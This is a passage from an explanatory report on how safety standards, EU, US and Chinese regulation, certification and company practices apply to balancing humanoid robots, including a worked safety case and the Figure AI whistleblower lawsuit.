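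Lee also asks whose way of walking a standard should treat as normal. Older adults are among the main intended users of care robots, but they are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. A detector that works for a healthy engineer walking across a laboratory may do worse with someone who shuffles or uses a cane. A committee could solve part of this problem fairly easily by specifying who must take part in the tests.

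ISO's *Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (ISO 18646-5, 2026) contains tests for legged robots. This is progress, because a year earlier the IEEE study group had found no such tests specifically for humanoids. But the abstract of the final draft says the document isn't intended for verifying or validating safety requirements. The standard also lets testers choose which aspects of performance to measure. A maker could truthfully advertise that its robot had done well in ISO walking tests without having shown that it was safe near people.

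### What the standards ask of AI in a safety function

ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related machine controls, has no specific requirements for learned software. ISO and the IEC began to address this in 2024 with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts uses of AI by how much they can affect a safety function:

- **Level A.** The AI is part of the safety function, like a learned detector that stops a robot when it finds a person.
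- **Level B.** Engineers use AI only while developing the safety function.
- **Level C.** The AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. A learned controller that often swings an arm towards people will trigger the safety stop more often.
- **Level D.** The AI can't affect the safety function, because the designers have separated the two.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. For class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. For class II they aren't, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and find other methods to show that it has them. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

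The tiny speed-limiting network proved correct earlier would probably be in class I. A learned person detector might be in class II, and a vision-language-action model that was a robot's only protection would probably be in class III. A designer who wants to use such a model is therefore better off keeping it at level C and using something simpler to stop the robot.

A technical report contains no requirements, so a product can't comply with it. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply requirements. Agility Robotics, which is contributing to the specification, wants it to cover two things makers should do: measure how well their AI performs, including whether it detects its own failures, and keep monitoring it after installation, because its accuracy can decline as conditions change.

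Measuring performance would be demanding because, by the earlier calculation, showing that a person detector met performance level d could take about 60 million encounters without a miss. A specification that required a measured miss rate but set no maximum would be easier to agree on and would still let customers compare products.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO can't make anyone follow its standards. In the European Union, a standard gains legal force in four steps:

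1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for standards that support a particular law.
2. CEN or CENELEC adopts a suitable standard, which may be identical to an ISO one.
3. The Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.
4. Authorities must then presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

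Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. A maker can use another solution if its technical file, the set of documents it keeps for the authorities, shows that the machine complies with the law. But this takes more work and carries more risk, because the maker has to justify its own tests and limits.

A project to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard began in March 2026, according to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Adoption alone won't give the standard legal force, because the Commission must also list it.

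If standards are late or the process is blocked, the Commission can write its own common specifications, which have the same legal effect. The European Union treats this as an exceptional fallback, and the Commission must first consider whether the delay is due to the technical difficulty of the subject. A delay in standards for balancing robots would probably be due to that difficulty.

Standards are often delayed. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also let companies use interim results to show that their products meet the law. That could help humanoid makers, who may launch two or three models before a committee finishes a standard.

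### EU machinery law from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the original text gave 14 January, but a correction changed the date. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* adds that there is no period in which makers can choose between the two laws. Machines lawfully placed on the market before 20 January 2027 can remain on sale.

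The regulation protects consumers as well as workers, so it covers home robots, which ISO 25785-1 does not. A maker must assess the risks over the machine's whole lifetime, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker must first remove hazards through design if possible, then add protective measures against those that remain, and finally warn users about any risk that is left. The maker of a humanoid with a kung fu routine can easily foresee children standing too close, so a warning in the manual would be a poor substitute for a check that the area is clear.

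These duties are mandatory, but if a maker can't fully meet one with current technology, it must instead come as close as possible. This matters for a robot that falls when it loses power, because nobody yet knows how to remove that hazard completely. A maker and an inspector could reasonably disagree about how close is close enough, and a detailed standard would help settle the question.

Makers can assess most machines themselves. The European Union requires an outside assessment for two categories that involve machine learning:

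- safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function
- machines with such a system built in, if nobody has sold that system separately. The assessor checks only the system, not the whole machine.

The outside assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. A robot maker that buys an already assessed detector doesn't need a second assessment just because it builds the detector into a robot. An ordinary light curtain is in a less strict category, and its maker can do the assessment itself if suitable harmonised standards cover the product.

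Whether learned software needs an outside assessment depends on what it is for. A detector that stops a robot when someone comes near needs one, but a vision-language-action model that decides how the robot moves generally doesn't, provided something else is responsible for safety. This works well if the separate safety function can handle everything the model might do, as a fence can for a robot arm.

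Humanoids are hard to classify under this distinction. A learned balance controller makes the robot walk, which is an ordinary function, but it also keeps a machine weighing 60 kilograms or more from falling on somebody. A notified body could reasonably call that a safety function. A maker might reply that the controller's purpose is walking and that protection comes from keeping people at a distance. The regulation's categories don't settle whether the controller is a safety function, and a third party's duty to examine the software most likely to cause a fall depends on that classification.

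"Self-evolving" is also ambiguous. Many robots use models that stop learning before they leave the factory. Cristal Standards (2025) argues in a blog post on compliance that these still count, because their behaviour comes from learning. On a narrower reading, a model that no longer changes isn't evolving. The regulation exempts software that is incapable of learning and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which doesn't describe a trained neural network very well. Its stated reasons for outside assessment include opacity and dependence on data, which remain when a model is frozen. The wider reading therefore seems more convincing, but the blog post has no legal authority.

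### When Europe's AI requirements reach robots

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Machinery was originally one of those products, so a maker could have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, most of the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

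KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary from Germany's commission for workplace safety and standardisation, gives that same date for AI built into other regulated products. The rules for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as certain recruitment systems, apply from 2 December 2027. Under the original timetable, all these rules would have applied by August 2027.

From January 2027, a person detector built with machine learning will need an outside assessment, but the detailed AI requirements may not apply until August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Incident reporting could be especially useful for humanoids, whose accidents are poorly documented.

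Industry welcomed the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology trade association, estimates that avoiding a double assessment will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure is a maximum, and the association lobbied for the change, but paying two assessors to examine the same detector would be wasteful.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards or human judgement, so its failure can injure or kill workers. The strength of this objection depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, also says the result will depend on what the new rules contain, and describes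 the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them.

The amending law also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant only for automation or convenience doesn't count. This avoids treating a robot's voice assistant as a safety system, but it also gives makers a reason to say that a borderline system, such as a balance controller, is meant for walking rather than for protection.

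### Are Europe's harmonised standards ready?

Most older standards will probably be listed under the new machinery regulation, but the new standards for AI are late. More than 800 harmonised standards support the old directive. In October 2026, IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reported that the Commission expected to list the vast majority of them by the end of the year. IBF Solutions sells compliance software and follows the process closely.

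Some of these standards will carry restrictions. For example, if an old standard doesn't cover the regulation's new tampering requirements, following it won't create a presumption that the machine meets them. A maker of fenced robot arms therefore has a few gaps to fill but can keep using most of its existing work.

The Commission also asked for new standards on self-evolving machinery, safety functions that depend on software or data, and autonomous mobile machines. It wanted them by 20 January 2026, a year before the Machinery Regulation applies. According to IBF Solutions, the standards bodies couldn't finish all of the work by then. EUROGIP reported in August that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the regulation.

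Until they exist, makers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the regulation's AI requirements. This will be of limited help because those standards are also late, and their delay was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. A general AI standard is also unlikely to specify how many people a robot's detector may miss.

### Workplace duties and recalls in the United States

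The United States has no federal safety regulation specifically for workplace robots. Under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, employers must keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. More specific OSHA rules, which cover humanoid robots as well as conveyor belts, require employers to guard dangerous machines and to shut off and lock their power before maintenance.

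OSHA can't enforce a voluntary standard directly, but it can use one as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. ISO 25785-1 could therefore affect American employers even if no law mentions it. For now, an inspector who thinks a company has placed a humanoid robot too close to its workers has less published guidance to rely on than one assessing a robot arm.

The general duty applies to employers and protects their workers. It doesn't require a robot maker to get approval before selling a product, and it doesn't protect a child who watches a robot dance at a shopping centre. Someone injured there would usually have to sue the maker or operator under state law, which may bring compensation but only after the injury.

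Regulators' power to recall a dangerous robot depends on the type of machine. NHTSA can require carmakers to recall vehicles with safety defects, and Waymo and Avride have both recalled their software. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of consumer products, which would include most home robots. Makers must generally notify the commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. OSHA can cite an employer for using a dangerous warehouse robot but can't order the maker to recall it.

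This difference matters more for learned controllers than for older machines. If an update makes a thousand warehouse robots more likely to fall, the hazard appears at every site at once, but OSHA deals with employers one at a time. A responsible maker would withdraw the update everywhere, and fear of lawsuits gives it another reason to.

Agility Robotics wrote in 2026 that bipartisan efforts in Congress were advancing regulation similar to Europe's, though the company didn't name a bill. The restrictions on foreign-made robots mentioned earlier limit which machines can enter the US market, but they don't regulate how a robot falls or how close it may come to a person.

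### China's plan for a hundred standards

China has the most ambitious programme of humanoid standards, but much of it is still only planned. On 28 February 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented a standard system for humanoids and embodied AI (HEIS). It has six parts: common terms, computing and AI models, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. Robot Today calls it a complete national standard and says China has overtaken ISO.

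The ministry's later announcement suggests that this is premature. *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes a draft guideline that was open for comment from 25 August to 23 September. The guideline proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028 and calls for more than 200 companies to promote and use them. A standard system of this kind sets out which standards a country needs and how they fit together, but specialists still have to write many of them.

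The planned standards will vary in legal force. China has mandatory national standards (GB) and recommended ones (GB/T). The target of 100 standards doesn't show how many will be binding or contain safety limits, because the plan also covers terminology, interfaces and ways of grading a robot's capabilities. General law already requires products to be free of unreasonable danger, and it did so when the robots kicked children in Xiangyang and Urumqi.

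HEIS grades a robot's intelligence from level 1 to level 5. A high grade may mislead buyers who take it as a sign of safety. In the household tests described earlier, extra training made a learned controller more capable but also more likely to cause harm. The grade also covers only the robot, so it can't account for where the robot works, whereas the revised ISO 10218 treats safety as a property of the whole application.

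The Chinese draft also proposes a unique identifier for each humanoid, which would let investigators link an accident to a particular machine and perhaps find others with the same fault. It includes standards for particular uses and for safety governance. After the Xiangyang accident, a park manager in China complained that operators had no common standard to follow. A standard on barriers and crowd distances would meet that need.

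Deployment is scheduled ahead of the standards. In June the ministry and China's regulator of state-owned companies launched an initiative to put humanoids into regular use in selected settings by the end of 2026 and to build the capacity to deploy them by the ten thousand. The 100 standards are due by 2028. People in those workplaces will therefore be near the robots before the standards exist, though testing the robots there first may well produce better standards.

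### Shipments and rules, by date

This table uses Counterpoint's figures for humanoids worldwide:

| Period | Humanoids | Safety standard for balancing robots | Law in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 16,000 installed | None | General safety law, including the EU's Machinery Directive |
| January to June 2026 | Over 22,000 shipped | None; ISO 25785-1 at committee draft | No major change |
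| July to September 2026 | Over 16,000 shipped | None; ISO 18646-5 tests walking, not safety | EU law now requires AI rules for machinery by August 2028 |
| From 20 January 2027 | Not yet known | None expected at first | EU Machinery Regulation |
| From about mid-2028 | Not yet known | ISO 25785-1, if on time, for workplaces closed to the public | EU's detailed AI requirements for machinery, by 2 August |

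If shipments stop growing and stay at 16,000 a quarter, another 112,000 humanoids would ship between October 2026 and the end of June 2028. Including those shipped in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, about 166,000 would ship before the standard is due. The number of balancing robots near people will be much smaller, because many humanoids will be in laboratories or behind barriers, and some have wheels and don't need to balance.

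Robots that work without barriers may also arrive before ISO 25785-1, which is planned for mid-2028. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected humanoids to start leaving their enclosures by about April 2028. Agility is due to deliver Digit 5 to its first customers in mid-2027.

### Could a standard come too early?

A standard written too soon can require the wrong design. An early standard for humanoids might have copied the rule for fixed arms and required robots to cut power whenever they lost the safety signal, which would have made them fall over. Agility settled on a controlled stop for Digit only after building and using the robots.

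Mistakes in standards can also last a long time. ISO 10218 went 14 years between major revisions, and ISO 13482 has gone about 12. A distance or force limit chosen for the humanoids of 2026 could still apply to very different machines in the late 2030s. Committees also don't yet have much research to draw on. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards.

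General legal duties are another reason for patience. An employer that lets a humanoid robot fall on a worker can already be breaking the law, and from January 2027 a manufacturer that ignores a foreseeable hazard will be violating the Machinery Regulation.

These duties help much less in deciding beforehand whether a robot is safe enough. One maker might accept a fall in every 100 emergency stops and another in every 10,000, and both could claim to have reduced the risk as far as possible. Waiting for a standard can also entrench bad designs. Lee warns in IEEE Spectrum that assumptions about safety can become part of products before regulators and users can question them. Once thousands of robots depend on a particular method of detecting people, makers will resist a standard that rules it out.

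A committee is less likely to choose the wrong design if it specifies results instead of methods. Novanta says the group writing ISO 25785-1 aims to do this. Such a standard might require that a fully loaded robot fall in at most one in 1,000 emergency stops, and let the maker decide whether it sits, kneels or takes another step. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 stops without a fall. That is a lot of testing, but a company that sells thousands of robots could do it.

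There is therefore a good case for waiting to set rules about how a robot must balance or which sensors it must use, but a weak one for delaying rules that don't depend on the design. Operators could keep spectators further away than a robot can travel, kick or fall, and makers could report injuries and keep operating logs. These measures don't have to wait for ISO 25785-1, which won't apply to public shows anyway.

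## What do robot makers do to show that their products are safe?

Because no finished standard covers balancing robots, their makers largely decide for themselves what evidence of safety to collect and how much of it to publish. They also have a lot of money at stake. Claims Journal reports that Agility Robotics has about $300 million in multiyear orders for Digit, but in 2025 it had revenue of about $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million. It planned to go public in 2026 at a value of $2.5 billion. These financial stakes are a good reason to ask what anyone outside the company has checked, though they don't make its safety claims false.

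### Which places come first

Agility Robotics says it began by asking what its robot should be safe for, where, and around whom. It chose to start with factory and warehouse work behind barriers. It plans to move on to restricted areas with trained staff, such as the back rooms of hospitals and shops, then to places open to the public, and eventually to homes. It expects to need more evidence at each step. The order makes sense because a warehouse can train its workers and mark its floor, but those measures wouldn't keep a toddler away from a robot.

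Other makers are in more of a hurry to reach homes. 1X has been taking orders for its home robot since October 2025. *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (Kalil, 2025) reports that Brett Adcock, chief executive of the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, announced early in 2025 that the company was speeding up its move into homes.

Hours behind barriers are poor evidence about collisions with people but should be fairly good evidence about falls, because a robot that falls over inside an enclosure would probably have fallen in an open aisle too. With 65,000 operating hours, Agility should be able to calculate a useful fall rate. In its account, Agility is frank about past design problems, including one that made Digit fall when communication failed, but it doesn't give the number of falls, injuries or near misses. A hypothetical 65 falls would mean one per 1,000 hours, and customers could use that rate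 to start working out how much clear floor they needed. Digit 5 has redesigned legs, so the old rate would be only a starting point.

Agility harshly criticizes companies whose robots strike people at demonstrations, concluding that they "have not prioritized their safety architectures". These companies are its competitors, and the evidence is less clear than Agility suggests, since the Xiangyang museum blamed the operator for its accident with a Unitree robot. The companies may differ more in who sets the limits on use. Agility has put every Digit in the field behind barriers, while at the Chinese shows, the museum or park decided how far back the crowd stood.

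### What a certificate covers

A certificate may cover one component, one safety function or a whole robot in a particular place, and buyers can easily mistake one kind of certificate for another.

In a June 2025 LinkedIn post that Kalil quotes, Robert Gruendel, then Figure's head of product safety, wrote that the company had designed what it believed was "the safest Li-ion battery on the humanoid robot market". A battery fire is a serious hazard, particularly in a home. But the battery is only one component, and even a certificate for a perfect one would not show how hard the robot's arm can hit somebody.

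The next step up is a safety function. Digit's performance level d applies only to its safety functions, not to the robot as a whole. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the robot also uses a communication method that lets its devices detect lost or corrupted safety messages.

The widest approval that Agility Robotics describes is the field evaluation at one customer's warehouse, which it acknowledges is site-specific. Yet in its advertising piece *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work*, the company invites customers to work with a maker of "certified fleets". An evaluation at one site can't certify a fleet, because another warehouse may have narrower aisles, a sloping floor or a different job for the robot.

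Agility also says it built Digit to comply with six standards, including ISO 13849, ISO 10218 and ISO 12100, the general standard for machine risk assessment. The company's own statement is weaker evidence than a certificate from somebody else. None of the six standards deals specifically with robots that have to balance.

Testing laboratories have limits too. OSHA's *Certificate of Recognition* for the testing company UL is valid only for testing and certification within a stated scope, though that scope can grow. According to PRIA's *UL LLC Levels Up*, a summary of a US government notice, OSHA added the test standard UL 3300 to its list from 31 December 2025. UL 3300 covers robots used in service, communication, information, education and entertainment, so it is much more relevant to a dancing humanoid than a standard for factory arms. The listing lets recognised laboratories use UL 3300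 if it is within their scope, but it doesn't show that any humanoid has passed.

### NVIDIA's inspection lab

In June 2026 NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a package of computers, software and inspection for companies that build robots. NVIDIA (2026) describes the inspection part as a laboratory that helps its partners prepare for certification. An independent body such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD or UL Solutions issues the final certificate, and six such bodies recognise the lab's work as part of their own process.

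NVIDIA says the lab will use three documents to check Digit: IEC 61508 (the general standard for functional safety in electronics), ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. The first two contain requirements that a product can meet or fail, but TR 5469 contains none, so an inspector can use it only to judge whether Agility has chosen sensible methods for its AI.

A preliminary inspection lets a robot maker fill gaps in its evidence before certification. If the lab finds that Agility has no evidence for how its detector performs in poor light, for example, Agility can collect some before it pays a certifier. Several robot makers can also reuse evidence about the NVIDIA computer they have in common. TÜV SÜD has already inspected the main chip and the core software against ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and TÜV Rheinland is inspecting the robotics versions. Some of the evidence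 from cars should apply to robots, because a chip is likely to fail in much the same ways in both. But the machines need to respond differently when the chip fails, because a car can brake to a halt, while a robot that stops may fall on someone.

NVIDIA's lab inspects products built on hardware and software that NVIDIA sells, which raises doubts about its impartiality. The lab has accreditation from ANAB, an American body that checks the competence and impartiality of inspectors and laboratories. This is a real safeguard, but the final certifier still has to examine the evidence itself, because its approval would add little if it relied on the lab's conclusions.

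Agility is using NVIDIA's computer to detect people so that Digit 5 can keep its distance from them, which is much easier to certify than safe physical contact. Quartz quotes Amit Goel, a senior director at NVIDIA, as saying that stopping for an obstacle "is not enough for a humanoid robot". A humanoid that passes someone a tool, for example, has to work out what it may touch and how hard it may push.

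### A safety case for one warehouse robot

A safety case can join these separate pieces of evidence by dividing one claim into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each.

Suppose a maker claims that its humanoid, which carries bins in one area of one warehouse with no barriers between it and people, will injure people at most once per 100,000 hours. That is a little under half the overall injury rate for US warehouse workers. Suppose also that people come close to the robot five times an hour, or 500,000 times in 100,000 hours, and that it should stop and sit down each time. The figures in this example are invented.

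| Smaller claim | Evidence | Injuries per 100,000 hours, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses no more than 1 person in 100,000, and no more than 1 miss in 10 injures someone | 300,000 encounters without a miss, and a study of what happens after one | 0.5 |
| The stop command fails less than once in a million hours | A certificate for performance level d | 0.1 |
| The robot falls in no more than 1 of 1,000 stops, and no more than 1 of those falls in 2,000 injures someone | 3,000 stops without a fall, and tests with dummies | 0.25 |

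The total is 0.85, so the claim seems to hold. Its weakest part is the estimate of harm from falls. Half a million stops would produce up to 500 falls. By the rule of three, testers would need about 6,000 falls among realistically placed dummies without a harmful hit to show that no more than 1 in 2,000 injures anyone, and those tests would destroy many robots. If the true figure were 1 in 50, there would be ten injuries per 100,000 hours, ten times as many as the maker claimed, even though the certificate for the stop command would still be valid.

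The maker could strengthen this part by having the robot stand still in nine encounters out of ten and sit down only in the tenth. The robot would then fall while sitting at most 50 times instead of 500. Testers would need about 600 falls with dummies, which is unpleasant but possible.

The table also leaves out falls that don't happen during a stop, such as when a humanoid's power fails or somebody bumps it with a trolley. Standing still more often would not prevent these falls. If they injured someone twice in a million hours, the total would rise to 1.05 and the claim would no longer hold.

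The best reason to write a safety case is probably to find gaps like this, since a list of certificates wouldn't reveal a hazard that none of them covers. Agility's public account covers several of the right subjects, including the detector and the controlled stop, but it gives no figures for how often the detector misses people or how often the robot falls during a stop. The company may well have shown such figures to customers or inspectors, but other people can't check the safety argument without them.

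### The lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety

Gruendel, whose LinkedIn post praised Figure's battery, sued the company less than five months later. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he filed his complaint on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns, which Figure denies.

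Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the filing at length. Gruendel says that when he joined in 2024, Figure had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his safety plan but, he says, told him they disliked written product requirements. If true, this would be a basic problem, because engineers can't verify a product without written requirements.

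Gruendel ran impact tests on the Figure 02 humanoid in July 2025. He says the robot moved at superhuman speed and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (six millimetres) deep in the steel door. Kalil mentions another incident in which a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head.

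The allegations about the workplace are more serious than the force figures. Many ordinary factory arms can break a skull, which is why they work behind fences, and the test shows the worst the robot can do, not how often it would do it. The workplace allegations concern the protection that such a powerful machine needs. According to Gruendel, employees stood close to the robots without barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. He says that Figure first cooperated on an emergency stop, then largely abandoned the work, including its certification, and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

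He also alleges that Figure, which was valued at $39 billion in 2025, showed investors a thorough safety plan and scaled it back after they invested. He says he warned managers that this could look fraudulent.

Figure fired Gruendel on 2 September 2025. A spokesperson told CNBC that the reason was poor performance and that the company would "thoroughly discredit" his claims in court. Gruendel says that Figure told him the reason was a change in business direction, and that it had given him a $10,000 raise and a warm review weeks before. The review counts against Figure's account, though good reviews are common and don't rule out a later dispute about his work. Gruendel's LinkedIn post said that Figure's approach "consistently prioritizes the highest risks", which seems to conflict with his complaints. But employees often defend their company in public while complaining inside it, so the post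 doesn't show that he invented the complaints, though it does show that such public statements are weak evidence of safety.

DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, sets out three legal grounds for Gruendel's lawsuit. Two are California laws against punishing employees who report suspected violations or complain about working conditions. Under the second, a court presumes retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the complaint, unless the employer rebuts that presumption. The third ground is wrongful termination in violation of public policy. Gruendel is seeking lost pay, damages and penalties.

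The case may never establish how dangerous the robots were. The first of those laws protects an employee who *reasonably believes* that he is reporting a violation, so Gruendel could win even if some of his fears were exaggerated. Figure could win by showing that it had other reasons to fire him, without proving that its robots were safe. A settlement might leave the test data private. Figure had not filed a response when Kalil wrote about the case in 2025.

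The account of Agility's safety practices comes from the company itself, and the account of Figure's comes from a man who is suing it, so they aren't enough to conclude that Agility takes safety seriously and Figure doesn't. A fair comparison would need the same records from both companies, covering stop tests, falls, near misses, and how managers responded to them.

### What safety researchers study

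Academic research could supply some of the evidence that makers don't publish. Sárosi's December 2025 review covers 121 studies published since 2021, most of which dealt with physical safety, such as how a robot can avoid collisions, yield when it touches someone or cope with a broken part. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards and regulation, or ethical and social questions such as whether people trust the robot.

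Cybersecurity matters to physical safety because an attacker may be able to switch off a protection that otherwise works. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of humanoid security, points out that humanoids rely on ordinary networked software such as Linux and receive updates over the air. Earlier studies mostly looked at one threat at a time, such as feeding false signals to a laser sensor. *SoK* argues that this approach overlooks the wider effects of an attack on one component. In the warehouse example, a single malicious update could disable the person detector on every robot at once, and none of the three rows in the table allows for that.

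Sárosi finds that key safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology. The number of papers on each subject can't establish this alone, because it reflects only what academics have published and depends on the reviewer's search terms and how he classified papers that covered two subjects. Much of the work on standards happens in committees, and much of the testing happens inside companies, so neither may appear in journals. Physical safety may also deserve most of the papers, since the humanoid injuries reported so far have come from kicks, collisions and falls rather than hacking.

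Dates are better evidence of a lag than counts. Agility had Digit working at Amazon in 2023, and ISO 25785-1 is due in about mid-2028. If the committee keeps to its schedule, the standard will come out about five years after that work at Amazon.
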